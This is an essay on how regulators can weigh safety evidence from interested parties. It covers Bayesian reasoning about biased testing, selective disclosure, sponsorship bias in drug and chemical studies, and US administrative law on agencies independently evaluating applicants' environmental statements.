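The firm and the tester pass the same share of safe products, so the whole difference comes from the 250 extra unsafe products that the firm passes. If the firm passed 95% of unsafe products too, its report would be worthless. A pass would be equally likely whether or not the product was safe, so the chance of safety would stay at 50% rather than fall below it. A regulator that completely distrusts the firm is left with what it knew before the report, and the burden of proof decides the case.

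A safeguard has to make it harder for an unsafe product to pass. The regulator may be able to do this even though it can't remove the firm's interest in selling the product. If inspections and strict test methods cut the firm's rate of false passes from 60% to 20%, a pass would raise the chance that the product is safe to about 83%.

More studies from the same firm may not help much. If the firm ran five tests and its errors in each were unrelated, five passes would raise the chance of safety to about 91%. But if whatever led the firm to pass a bad product once, such as a habit of choosing low doses, affects all five tests equally, the regulator learns no more from five passes than from one, and the chance stays at 61%. Guerrero makes a similar point about experts, whose agreement is reassuring only if they don't all have the same incentives. Knowing that a pesticide file contains 100 company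 studies therefore isn't enough to tell how much independent support the studies give one another.

### Why a flat discount is too crude

None of this gives a regulator the 60%, so the regulator would have to estimate how often firms pass unsafe products. A natural shortcut is to mark down all company evidence by a fixed amount. Readers of research already do something like this. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios, Lancieri and colleagues (2025) estimated that people value a paper 39% less, on average, when its authors have a conflict of interest, and found that current disclosure practices don't close the gap.

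Casini and Landes (2024), in *Conflict of Interest and the Principle of Total Evidence*, object to discounting all industry-sponsored medical trials by the same amount. Drug companies have more money than most university departments, so they can afford larger and better designed trials. A company's involvement can therefore improve a study even as it biases the result, and Casini and Landes build a Bayesian model that separates these two effects. They argue that a flat discount treats the conflict of interest only as a source of bias. They also regard it as an injustice to mark down good studies because they belong to a suspect class.

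A pass from a disinterested tester can be weaker evidence of safety than a pass from the firm if the tester's methods are poor. For example, an underfunded academic laboratory with no stake in the product might run tests so small that it passes 80% of safe products and 55% of unsafe ones. Using the earlier numbers, a pass from this laboratory would raise the chance of safety to about 59%, slightly less than a pass from the firm would.

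Casini and Landes conclude that a reader should take account of both the quality of a study and the conflict behind it, because sponsored trials remain more likely to report favourable results even after researchers allow for differences in design and size. When research hasn't measured the effects of quality and conflict well enough, their model may not show which is larger, so a regulator might know that it ought to adjust for a conflict without knowing by how much.

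There is also a middle position for hearers whose only evidence is what an interested source tells them. Suppose that a company's scientists privately put the harmless dose of a chemical at 2 milligrams, and the agency knows from long experience that companies tend to report such doses somewhat too high. The agency can correct for this bias and be justified in believing that the true figure is near 2. Its belief will be less accurate than the scientists' because it won't recover their exact estimate, and the gap will grow with the company's incentive to exaggerate. Game-theoretic models support this position but suggest that such justification arises only in the long run, once both sides have learned what to expect from each other. The position therefore applies better to a pesticide maker with decades of applications behind it than to a new firm with a new kind of product.

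### Bad news from the company

A firm's interest gives it a reason to report a pass but not a fail. In the table, 225 products fail the firm's tests, and 200 of them are unsafe. A fail is eight times as likely for an unsafe product as for a safe one, while a pass is only about 1.6 times as likely for a safe product as for an unsafe one, so the regulator learns far more from a fail than from a pass.

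A fail from the independent tester is still stronger evidence than a fail from the firm, because in the example both wrongly fail safe products equally often. A real firm would probably repeat an unwelcome test before reporting it to the regulator. If the firm wrongly failed only 1% of its safe products and still reported a fail for 40% of the unsafe ones, its fail would mean a 98% chance that the product was unsafe, compared with 95% for the tester's.

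EPA could rely on Syngenta's studies when it concluded that isocycloseram threatens honeybees, because the company had no obvious reason to invent the harm, though it might have had a reason to understate it. An agency in this position can be confident that the harm exists but less confident that the company has measured its full extent.

An admission isn't always a sign of candour. EPA requires the standard bee tests, so Syngenta had little choice about running them, and the results are little evidence of how open it was where it did have a choice. A speaker can also admit a small fault to be believed about a large one. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) proposes rules for how an AI system should weigh what it hears, including giving credit for costly signals, but that only makes sense if the source really loses something by sending them. A company about to replace an old product with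 a new one may lose very little by reporting that the old one is harmful.

A regulator can sometimes change what the company stands to gain. Guerrero describes officials at China Southern Airlines who had to make sure that the airline's computers could handle the date change at the start of the year 2000. They were in the air when it happened, so they had a strong reason to get the answer right. Guerrero points out that such arrangements make trust unnecessary more than they justify it, and that they need an outcome outsiders can observe. A plane crash is easy to observe, but if a pesticide residue slightly raised the rate of some disease over thirty years, it would be very hard to penalize anyone for having called it safe.

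### Whether data are testimony

A defender of current practice might say that this concern is irrelevant because companies mostly submit data. EPA can redo the statistics, and whether a calculation is correct doesn't depend on who paid for it.

*Epistemic Constitutionalism* suggests that hearers judge what they can inspect, such as logic or arithmetic, without regard to its source, and consider the source when a claim rests on testimony. But a table of results contains a lot of testimony. Although EPA could check its own division of 2 milligrams by 100, it had to trust that the laboratory had given the rats that dose and that the tables left out nothing important.

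Raw data help an agency catch a misleading summary, but they are themselves a report of events the agency did not witness, written by people who did. Casini and Landes list several ways in which a conflict of interest can bias a trial, including poorly chosen doses, selective reporting and outright fabrication. They say that inspecting the study report and its data typically can't rule all of these out. Checklists for scoring trial quality miss them for the same reason.

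*Financial Conflicts of Interest and Criteria for Research Credibility* (2014) examines a proposal to judge research by criteria of quality, regardless of who funded it. It concludes that such criteria are likely to be ineffective or impractical in many cases. It also denies that all research funded by an interested party is suspect, since some conditions put research at much greater risk than others. So the objection is partly right. Submitted data deserve more trust than a bare assurance, and how much more depends on which parts of the company's account somebody else can check.

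The design of a study is the easiest part to check, because it is written down for any toxicologist to criticise. Checking the laboratory's work usually takes an inspector. Omissions are the hardest to check, because there is nothing in the file to inspect. An agency that receives nine accurate studies can't learn from them that the company also ran a tenth. Vorms, in *All the truth?*, uses a fictional case to show how true and honest testimony can mislead people who misjudge its relevance, and notes that someone who wants to deceive can exploit the same misunderstandings.

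## Selective disclosure and how far it distorts the evidence

A company discloses selectively when it reports true results but leaves out others that would change the conclusion, for example by omitting a study from its file. Economists have shown that under certain conditions a company gains nothing by doing this.

### Why a company might reveal everything

Milgrom and Roberts (1985), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, studied decision makers who get their information from people with a stake in the decision. These people can hold information back, but the decision maker can verify whatever they provide.

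Suppose products come in ten equally common grades, from 1 (dangerous) to 10 (very safe). Each firm knows its product's grade and can either prove it or keep quiet, but can't fake it. The regulator puts fewer restrictions on products with better grades, so every firm wants the regulator to think its grade is high.

If all the firms kept quiet, the regulator would reasonably assume that each had the average grade, 5.5. Firms with grades of 6 or more would then do better by proving their grades. Once they had, only firms with grades 1 to 5 would be silent. Their average is 3, so firms with a 4 or a 5 would disclose too. That leaves grades 1 to 3, with an average of 2, so firms with a 3 would disclose. Firms with a 2 would follow, because the average of the last two grades is 1.5. Firms with a 1 gain nothing by disclosing, but the regulator can infer their grade from their silence.

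A regulator that understands this can treat every silent firm's product as a 1 from the start, which gives any firm with a better product a reason to prove it.

Many regulators only approve or reject a product, which changes the result a little. If the regulator approves everything graded 6 or higher, a firm whose product is a 9 can stop disclosing evidence once it has proved that the product is at least a 6. The regulator then learns less and may lack the details it needs to write a good label. But it still won't approve a bad product, because a firm whose product is a 4 can't truthfully show that it is at least a 6.

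The burden of proof in pesticide law works similarly. An applicant that leaves out a required study normally gets no registration. Syngenta's bee studies weakened the case for isocycloseram, but omitting them would have hurt the application more.

### What the regulator has to know

Milgrom and Roberts's result depends on a decision maker who thinks strategically and is well informed about both the matter and what the interested party wants. Real regulators may not think strategically, and they may lack either kind of information.

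Some people are not suspicious enough when information is withheld. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes a simple disclosure game in which players with good news disclosed it and players with bad news tended to withhold it. Many receivers underestimated how bad the withheld news was unless they got repeated feedback on their mistakes. The players who withheld bad news had, on average, correctly predicted how receivers would react. An agency toxicologist is probably warier than a player in an experiment but may get even less feedback, since a mistake about a pesticide can take decades to show up and may never be noticed.

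A regulator can also misjudge what the company wants, for instance when the company is about to replace the product. If the regulator can't tell which result the company would prefer, it doesn't know what "assuming the worst" would mean when a study is missing.

The regulator also needs some idea of what evidence should exist. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman with a chart showing that one model costs less over its lifetime than some of its competitors. A buyer who knows the market will wonder about the models missing from the chart, but other buyers will see only that the recommended furnace costs less.

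Even a well-informed and suspicious regulator can be misled when some firms have no grade to report. Suppose that half of all firms have never tested their products, and that the regulator can't tell which ones. Untested products are as good as any others, with an average grade of 5.5. The regulator can no longer assume that every product with an undisclosed grade is a 1, because it would be badly wrong about most of them. A sensible estimate for these products is about 4.6, so firms that know their grade is 4 or lower can hide among the untested ones.

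An agency can take away this excuse by making the test compulsory, but it has less leverage when it writes a general rule and no firm needs its approval. *Seeking Truth for Power* (Coglianese, Zeckhauser and Parson, 2004) points out that firms are often the best source on the risks of their products and the cost of reducing them, and that disclosing some of this information will hurt them. After a series of blowouts in Firestone tyres, for example, American safety officials had to work out how far heat, underinflation, the tyres or the vehicles were to blame.

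Coglianese and his co-authors compare an industry's silence to a collective action problem. Firms are better off if they all keep quiet, but one of them may gain by talking. They suggest that a regulator can sometimes serve the public by developing a close relationship with a single firm, although critics might call this capture. They also argue that regulators need some secrecy to obtain information from industry. That secrecy conflicts with the idea that people who bear a risk should be able to see and contest the evidence. A regulator that promises confidentiality may learn more, but everyone else then has to trust its account.

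### Ten tries at one test

Suppose that an unsafe product has a 5% chance of passing a safety test by luck. If the firm runs the test ten times, and luck in one test has nothing to do with luck in the next, the chance of at least one pass is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

The firm can then send the regulator one genuine pass, omit the failures, and accurately report that the test passes only 5% of unsafe products.

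Selective disclosure can have a large effect on the regulator's decisions. Suppose half of 1,000 products are safe, and a safe product passes a test 95% of the time while an unsafe one passes 5% of the time. If every firm tests once and reports the result, 475 safe products and 25 unsafe ones pass, so a product that passes is 95% likely to be safe. If every firm can test up to ten times and report only a pass, practically all the safe products pass, along with about 200 unsafe ones, so a product that passes is only 71% likely to be safe.

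A regulator can't solve this problem by being more suspicious. If it assumed that every firm had run the test many times, a pass would mean very little, even from a firm that had tested once. An honest firm can prove that a study exists much more easily than it can prove that no other study does. The argument about the ten grades fails here because in that example each firm had only one thing to disclose.

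Repeating a test helps the firm only if luck decides the outcome. A product that passes because the dose is too low will pass the first time, so the firm has no failures to hide.

Instead of repeating a whole experiment, a firm can measure ten outcomes in one study or analyse the same data in ten ways. These attempts are related, so the chance of a false pass is usually below 40%, but they cost much less. Reutlinger's *What is Epistemically Wrong with Research Affected by Sponsorship Bias?* describes the case of Celebrex, an arthritis drug whose maker sponsored a year-long study. A leading medical journal published results from only the first six months, which suggested that the drug had fewer side effects than older ones. Over the full year, Celebrex had no advantage over older and cheaper drugs.

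A regulator's standard of proof affects how often firms will gamble on a trial of an unpromising product. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, puts the average cost of a late-stage drug trial at $35 million. If approval is worth $1 billion to a company, a 5% chance of passing is worth $50 million, so the trial is worth running even for a drug the company knows is useless. If the regulator tightened its test so that only 1% of useless drugs passed, the chance would be worth $10 million, and the company would lose money on average by running the trial. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) argues more generally that looser standards encourage more trials of less promising drugs. It proposes contracts that cap a company's earnings according to the strength of its evidence.

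A less radical solution is to make companies register each trial publicly before it begins, so that outsiders can count the attempts. Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, examined drug trials reported to the main American registry before the drugs were approved. Among trials that had not been registered in advance, the number of results jumped just past the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a jump there, but one would expect it if some companies or researchers kept trying until they got a significant result, or withheld disappointing ones.

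### Advice from opposing sides

A regulator that doesn't know enough to be properly suspicious may still learn something from a company's opponents. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition between interested parties is generally not enough to protect a naive or badly informed decision maker, but that the decision maker can know less if the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed.

*Environmental Regulation Informed by Biased Stakeholders* (Ambec and Coria, 2026) models how a regulator should treat advice from parties whose biases it knows. Everyone except the regulator knows a product's benefit $V$ and its harm $D$. The regulator should approve the product if $V/D$ is at least 1. Each party can only recommend approval or a ban, and the regulator can't verify their advice.

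Suppose a firm counts harm at half its true weight and an environmental group counts it double. The firm will recommend approval whenever the ratio of benefit to harm is at least 0.5, and the group only when it is at least 2. If the firm recommends a ban, the ratio must be below 0.5, so the regulator can safely ban the product. If the group recommends approval, the regulator can safely approve it. Most of the time the two will disagree, and the regulator will learn only that the ratio is between 0.5 and 2.

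Hearing both sides still reduces mistakes, because a regulator that hears only from the firm will sometimes approve bad products and one that hears only from the group will sometimes ban good ones. When the two disagree, advice from a national government can narrow the range further, even though the regulator doesn't know which way that government leans.

Ambec and Coria then compared the model with European decisions on especially hazardous chemicals, such as those that cause cancer. The question each time was whether to put the chemical on a list of substances that firms need permission to use. By February 2022, the European Chemicals Agency had proposed 202 chemicals, and 120 had ended up on the list. The study sorted 4,939 comments from public consultations by whether they supported regulation:

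| Who commented | Number of comments | Share supporting regulation | Average support for chemicals later regulated | Average support for the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms and industry groups | 3,610 | 3% | 11% | 4% |
| National authorities | 671 | 81% | 90% | 78% |
| NGOs and environmental groups | 658 | 90% | 94% | 92% |

The last two columns give each chemical equal weight, however many comments it attracted, which is why both averages for firms are above 3%.

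As the model predicts, firms' support was more common for chemicals that the authorities later regulated. NGOs' support hardly differed, because they supported nearly everything. But this is only a correlation, and Ambec and Coria don't claim that the comments caused the decisions. A very hazardous chemical is more likely to be listed regardless of the comments, and firms are also more willing to support regulating it. When Ambec and Coria controlled for hazards and how widely firms used each chemical, the link with firms' support remained but was no longer significant at the 5% level.

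One result fits the model badly. If one firm's support for a ban were enough to get a chemical regulated, the authorities would have regulated every chemical that had such support. But at least one firm had supported regulation for 52% of the chemicals that stayed off the list, compared with 40% of those that went on it. Ambec and Coria suggest that some firms may have wanted to raise their rivals' costs or keep competitors out. If so, a firm that asks for regulation isn't always arguing against its own interest, and a regulator that assumes otherwise will give the firm's advice too much weight.

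Ambec and Coria also cite a more direct comparison, between companies' assessments and those of technical experts. In 2017 the European Chemicals Agency examined firms' estimates of the benefits and costs to society of continuing to use hazardous chemicals. Taken together, the firms estimated the benefits at 100 times the costs, while the experts estimated them at 15 times the costs.

Both ratios favour continued use, so the gap wouldn't change the overall verdict, but it could matter in close cases. If firms always overstated the ratio by the same factor, a use that a firm rated at 5 to 1 would actually do more harm than good. Ambec and Coria say it is hard to tell whether the firms were acting strategically or assessing risks poorly. The regulator has to correct the number in either case.

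### How large sponsorship bias is

Sponsorship bias is a systematic tilt in a study's results or conclusions towards the interests of whoever paid for it. Most measurements of this bias come from medicine, where researchers can compare many trials of similar treatments.

Cochrane's 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers that had compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. These papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as the other studies to find that the sponsor's product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. Their conclusions also agreed less often with their own results.

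The review is much less useful to a regulator worried about safety. Only four papers compared results on harms, and the estimate was so imprecise that sponsored studies might have been anywhere from a third less likely than other studies to report favourable results on harms to nearly three times as likely.

The pattern isn't universal, even for benefits. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* counted 11 earlier studies of sponsorship in surgery; five found a link with positive results and six did not. The more recent *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found favourable results in 92% of trials funded by industry alone and 80% of those funded by industry and others together. Both figures are high, perhaps partly because people cite successful trials more often.

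Oostrom, an economist, compared trials that had different funders but tested exactly the same psychiatric drugs, to account for the possibility that companies get good results because they know which of their drugs are promising and test those. For example, Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and paid for 14 trials comparing it with Prozac, made by its competitor Eli Lilly. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials that others had funded.

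Across all the drugs in Oostrom's study, a drug looked 49% more effective when its manufacturer had sponsored the trial. She found little sign that companies had designed their trials differently, at least in the features she could observe, such as dose, length and the patients' age. Most of the effect arose because trials were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug did well, and the difference shrank when she added unpublished trials. It was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring trials to be registered in advance, although other practices changed around the same time.

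Antidepressants also show how different the evidence can look to a regulator and to everyone else. Turner and colleagues (2008) compared what the FDA knew about trials of 12 antidepressants with what doctors could read in journals. The FDA had records of 74 trials, with 12,564 patients, because companies had to register the trials they meant to use in support of approval. The figures in *Reporting bias in medical research* give this picture:

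| FDA's view of the trial | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |

A doctor who read every published article would have seen positive results in 48 of 51 trials, or 94%. The FDA considered 51% of the trials positive. The published trials also made the drugs look about a third more effective than the FDA's data did, though the gap varied by drug. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that for fluoxetine (Prozac), the estimated benefit was 10% lower in the FDA's data than in the journals, and for nefazodone it was 41% lower.

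These findings are worrying for doctors and patients but fairly reassuring about the FDA, because companies' selective publication didn't hide the failed trials from the agency. They also count against the idea that published research is always the safer source, since a regulator that had relied on the journals would have been badly misled.

Oostrom estimates very roughly that properly discounting sponsored trials would reduce approvals of psychiatric drugs by 10%. That seems high if most of the bias comes from unpublished trials and the FDA can already see them. An agency that has all the results presumably needs to discount them less than a doctor who has only the favourable ones.

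The most striking figures on toxicity are for bisphenol A, an ingredient in plastics. Reutlinger takes them from a 2005 survey by vom Saal and Hughes, which found that 90% of publicly funded low-dose studies reported significant effects, while none of the industry-funded studies did. One likely reason is that some industry studies used a strain of rat known to be insensitive to oestrogen-like chemicals. Two industry-funded studies included DES, a synthetic oestrogen known to cause cancer, as a standard check that the test could detect an effect. The tests detected no effect from DES, and the published articles didn't say that it had been included as a check. Later industry studies left this check out.

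The choice of rat strain doesn't explain the whole difference, though. After vom Saal and Hughes excluded studies that used the insensitive strain, 94 of 98 government-funded studies still reported effects, compared with none of the eight funded by industry. A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Industry's other choices may account for some of it. Academics may have contributed too, because studies that find no effect are harder to publish and do less for a career. A significant effect in a mouse doesn't necessarily mean harm to a person, so the figures don't show which group was closer to the truth about human health.

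### What laboratory rules can and can't fix

Companies can reasonably reply that their safety studies follow stricter rules than academic research does. Good laboratory practice, a set of legal requirements for safety studies, obliges laboratories to write down their plan in advance, keep the raw data, and have staff who aren't involved in the study check the work. University laboratories usually don't work under these rules, and many couldn't afford to.

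Regulators also prescribe protocols for the standard tests, covering roughly how many animals to use, how long to expose them and what to measure. This leaves a company less freedom to try ten analyses and report the best one, whereas an academic toxicologist can choose an unusual test, measure thirty things and write about the two that changed. Protocols also make studies of different products easier to compare. And because of them the regulator knows what evidence to expect, which was one of the conditions for Milgrom and Roberts's result.

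Medical research gives this reply some support. The Cochrane review found that sponsored trials were 1.25 times as likely as other trials to have adequate blinding, meaning that patients or researchers didn't know who was getting which treatment. It found no clear difference on the other standard measures of quality.

But the same review found that sponsored trials favoured the sponsor's product anyway, and the usual quality checks couldn't explain why. A laboratory can follow every rule about records and still use a strain of rat that doesn't respond to the chemical. Even an accurate record of that experiment wouldn't show whether the chemical is harmful. Prescribed protocols help only if the agency has chosen sensitive tests and keeps them up to date.

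The rules help expose missing studies, but not enough. American laboratories have to keep a master schedule of the studies they carry out under good laboratory practice, so an inspector could in principle discover a study that never reached the agency. But the inspector would have to look for it, and the company may have used several laboratories or done its exploratory work outside the rules. I would trust a company's account of a compulsory rat study more than many academic papers, but I would put much less trust in its silence about any work that wasn't compulsory.

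### Whether it matters who paid

Philosophers disagree about whether readers can judge a study properly without considering who funded it. Reutlinger's account of sponsorship bias suggests that they can, at least in principle. On this account, biased research is epistemically wrong if and only if the researchers make false claims about how strongly their data support a hypothesis. Reutlinger refers to sponsors to define sponsorship bias, but not to explain what is wrong with the research.

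If a bisphenol A study uses a strain of rat that barely responds to such chemicals, it will probably find nothing whether or not bisphenol A causes cancer, so the result gives hardly any support to the claim that it doesn't. In the Celebrex case, the first six months of data supported the company's claim, but the full year's data didn't.

Reutlinger's third example is Sheldon Sommers, a scientist paid by a body that the tobacco industry funded. Sommers testified in court that smoking was not a cause of lung cancer "in the scientific sense", because a cause had to be both necessary and sufficient for its effect. Smoking fails that definition because some people who get lung cancer never smoked and some smokers never get it. Hardly anything else in medicine would count as a cause either. A judge could have seen the flaw without knowing who was paying Sommers.

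Torsten Wilholt instead faults biased research for breaking the methodological conventions of its field, while Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway emphasize its disagreement with expert consensus. Reutlinger replies that neither view covers exactly the right cases, but regards both as useful complements to the evidential account.

Wilholt's view appeals to regulators because their staff can check whether a study followed a convention more easily than they can measure how strongly the study supports a conclusion. But a company could follow an outdated convention exactly and still produce misleading results, and a careful scientist might have good reason to break a convention.

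These accounts explain what makes a study bad, but a reader also needs a way to tell when one is bad. Someone reading one of the 11 antidepressant articles that presented a doubtful trial as positive couldn't have seen the FDA's file, and the article might have looked sound. That supports the doubts in *Financial Conflicts of Interest and Criteria for Research Credibility* about criteria that ignore funding. The sponsor's funding makes it more likely that something relevant is missing from the article, even though it doesn't make the article wrong.

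The sponsor's name is a more useful clue when an agency has only the studies that a company chose to send, because the agency then has few other clues. In Oostrom's data, the sponsorship effect was smaller among preregistered trials. An agency that knew about every trial and had all the results would learn much less from the sponsor's name, although it might still want to look closely at the choice of dose or comparison drug.

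## Independent evaluation in American administrative law

When someone challenges a regulator's decision in an American court, judges usually review the record, meaning the evidence and arguments the agency had in front of it, to decide whether the agency did what the law requires. Because applicants supply much of that record, judges have had to decide how much of the analysis an agency must do itself.

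### What a reviewing court asks

The standard account of how much evidence a decision needs comes from the Supreme Court's *Universal Camera Corp. v. National Labor Relations Board* (1951). The board had ordered a company to reinstate an employee after finding that it had fired him for testifying in a labour case. By law, courts had to accept the board's findings if "substantial evidence" supported them. That means more than a scintilla, and enough that a reasonable person could accept the conclusion, even if the judge does not.

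Some courts had applied this test by looking only for evidence that supported the board. The justices ruled that judges must read the whole record and count whatever in it "fairly detracts" from the evidence for the decision. That included a report by the board's own hearing examiner, who had recommended dismissing the case. By the same logic, if an agency overrules a written objection from one of its toxicologists, a court must consider the objection as long as it is in the record. But judges must respect an agency's expertise, and they may not overturn its choice between two defensible views.

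The substantial evidence test does not depend on who produced the evidence. The pesticide statute uses the same test, so a rat study that Syngenta paid for can be substantial evidence that a dose is harmless. Reviewing the whole record protects the public best when the record includes evidence from a source other than the company, but records for new products often don't.

Courts also examine an agency's reasoning. In 1977 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered carmakers to fit new cars with either airbags or automatic seatbelts, both of which protect people who don't buckle up. The agency expected airbags in 60% of cars, but by 1981 the carmakers planned to put automatic belts in about 99%, and owners could easily detach most of these belts permanently. The agency decided that the requirement might do little good for its cost of about $1 billion and withdrew it, and insurance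 companies sued.

The Supreme Court held in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983) that an agency must examine the relevant data and show a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". A court will normally reject a rule if the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem or gave an explanation that contradicts its own evidence. Judges may not supply missing reasons or accept reasons that the agency's lawyers think of later.

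The agency lost because it hadn't written a single sentence about requiring airbags alone, although it still believed that airbags saved lives. The justices objected to the conclusion it drew from the carmakers' account of their own plans, not to its reliance on that account. If companies choose the one permitted option that doesn't work, the obvious response is to stop permitting it. An agency can therefore go wrong even with accurate information from the regulated party if it also adopts that party's view of what the choices are.

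Both tests depend on whether the evidence and reasoning are sound, regardless of who did the reasoning. An agency might therefore pass them by signing a competent analysis that the applicant wrote.

### Seeing the data

People can contest only evidence they have seen. In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the federal appeals court in Washington reviewed EPA's limits on dust from new cement plants. EPA had based the limits partly on tests at working plants, but it released the test details only after the rule was final. The court held that an agency can't properly base a rule on data that, to a critical degree, only the agency knows.

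Regulated companies won that case. They needed the data to challenge a rule that would cost them money. But neighbours and campaigners can use the same disclosure duty when an agency bases a weak rule on industry's figures. The duty's legal basis is disputed. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, argued in 2008 that it had no basis in the text of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how agencies make decisions. His colleagues applied it anyway. Because the duty concerns rules, someone who wants the studies behind a single approval often has to request them under freedom-of-information law, and the company may reply that they contain trade secrets.

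### The power line in Greene County

In 1968 the Power Authority of the State of New York applied to the Federal Power Commission to build a hydroelectric storage plant southwest of Albany. The commission licensed the plant but held back approval of its three high-voltage lines. Nobody objected to two of them, and the commission approved those without a hearing. The third would cut a strip 150 feet wide and about 35 miles long through the Durham Valley and the country around it. The county planning board, the town of Durham and a group of local landowners objected to it.

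By then the National Environmental Policy Act required federal agencies to produce a "detailed statement" of the environmental effects of any major action, and of the alternatives to it. Under the commission's rules, the applicant had to write one. Commission staff had to write their own only if nobody contested the application, although a contested application would seem to need more care. The Power Authority began its statement by declaring that the line would have no significant adverse impact. The commission checked that the document was in the proper form and sent it to six other public bodies for comment.

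The objectors went to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. In *Greene County Planning Board v. Federal Power Commission* (1972), the court held that the commission had "abdicated a significant part of its responsibility" by substituting the applicant's statement for its own. The same court had sent back one of the commission's licences in the 1965 *Scenic Hudson* case, which concerned a similar plant at Storm King Mountain. It said then that an agency claiming to represent the public may not act as "an umpire blandly calling balls and strikes" between the parties, and in *Greene County* it found that the commission had done so again.

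Their most obvious worry was that an applicant would base its statement on "self-serving assumptions", and they gave the opening sentence as an example. The problem isn't confined to for-profit companies. The applicant here was a public authority, and anyone who has spent years planning a power line will tend to favor it.

The court also could not count on the objectors to correct the statement. They had little money and few experts, and the commission had refused to give them free transcripts or hold hearings in their county. They had to sue to get documents. They asked the court to make the commission or the Power Authority pay their expenses. The judges agreed that a lack of money could hamper the objectors and that paying for experts after the hearings would be too late, but found no clear authority to order payment. They also saw no compelling need for it, since the commission would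 now have to do its own analysis. In effect, the judges treated the agency's evaluation as a partial substitute for a well-funded opponent.

The judges also feared that if the applicant's statement framed the discussion from the start, good alternatives might drop out before anyone had studied them. The statement covered the applicant's preferred route and two others. The Power Authority was already looking into another large storage plant, which might change the best place for the line or make the line unnecessary. The commission thought it had no duty to consider a project that nobody had yet applied for, but the court disagreed.

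The commission had a reasonable defence, because its staff had done field research and were testifying at the hearings, where the objectors could cross-examine them and the applicant's witnesses. Cross-examination is a good way to expose a weak study, but the court thought that separate pieces of testimony couldn't replace a single coherent analysis that everyone could challenge. It ordered the staff to write one before the hearing examiner's initial decision, and gave the objectors the right to question witnesses about it.

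The court left the commission free to gather information as it saw fit, including from the applicant, the Power Authority. It even allowed the commission to circulate the applicant's statement when asking other agencies for advice. The court required independent evaluation, but the evidence could still come mostly from the applicant.

### Facts and framing

The commission resisted. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Delegation of the Drafting of Environmental Impact Statements* (1972), it went on to issue notices that hearings on at least 23 more applications would use the applicant's own statement. The commission and another licensing agency, the Interstate Commerce Commission, pleaded a shortage of staff, saying they couldn't control how many applications arrived and had no budget for more people.

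The *Reporter* suggested that applicants could carry out or pay for factual studies, as long as they gave their sources and methods and the agency could verify the results, but that they shouldn't draft the statement, because whoever drafts it frames the issues and decides what to emphasise. The Power Authority, for instance, could have counted the houses within sight of its line, and an official could have checked the count by driving along the route. The commission should have decided whether spoiling the view from 200 houses is a "significant" impact, because that is a matter of judgement.

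The article also described a danger that the judges hadn't mentioned. Freedom-of-information law applies to federal agencies but not to private applicants, so when an applicant does the analysis, objectors can't obtain its working papers unless the agency asks for them.

### Sponsors as authors

In 2023 Congress required agencies to set up procedures that let a project's sponsor, usually the applicant, prepare the environmental impact statement under the agency's supervision. The agency must "independently evaluate" the document and take responsibility for its contents.

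Soon after the amendment passed, *Having the Fox Guard the Henhouse?*, an article on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, outlined possible readings of those words. An agency might only have to certify that it had evaluated the statement, or it might have to consult other agencies or write its own assessment of the disputed points. The article compared the arrangement to trial judges' common practice of asking both sides to draft findings. Appeal courts tend to disapprove when a judge just signs the winner's draft. The article also pointed out that the amended law, oddly, puts tighter conditions on state agencies that write statements for federally funded projects than on private companies.

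The amendments also shortened the time for checking sponsors' drafts. The Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025) explains that an agency generally has two years to complete a full statement, which is limited to 150 to 300 pages. If the agency misses the deadline, the sponsor can take it to court. Legal Planet pointed out that sponsors would need to finish their drafts well before the deadline to leave time for an independent review.

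Since July 2025, sponsors have been able to pay for a faster review. Under the U.S. Code's *Project sponsor opt-in fees for environmental reviews* (2025), an agency that receives the fee must finish a full statement within a year of announcing it. For an environmental assessment, the shorter document that agencies use when they expect no significant effects or aren't sure, the limit is 180 days instead of a year. The fee is 125% of the expected cost of preparing the document, or of supervising the work if the sponsor does all the writing. If a full statement would cost $2 million to prepare and $300,000 to supervise, a sponsor that writes it cuts its fee from $2.5 million to $375,000 and gets the same deadline, though it must then pay its own consultants.

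The Supreme Court had meanwhile told judges to interfere less. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025, concerned a planned railway in Utah that would carry crude oil. The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees environmental reviews, wrote in the Federal Register (2026) that the justices had announced a "course correction" and directed lower courts to give "substantial deference" to agencies' reasonable conclusions. According to the Council, the justices said overly prescriptive judges had made agencies afraid of lawsuits, which led to slower reviews and longer statements. The Council was not a neutral reader, since it cited the ruling while abolishing its own regulations.

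Those regulations had guided every federal agency's environmental reviews since 1978, and the Council had updated them in 2024 to reflect the new law on sponsors. It withdrew them in 2025, after President Trump revoked the order it thought gave it its authority, and made the repeal final in January 2026. It had received about 108,000 comments, most of them form letters, and changed nothing in response. Legal Planet had expected the Council to work out how agencies should keep sponsors' statements unbiased and reliable, but each agency now has to decide that for itself.

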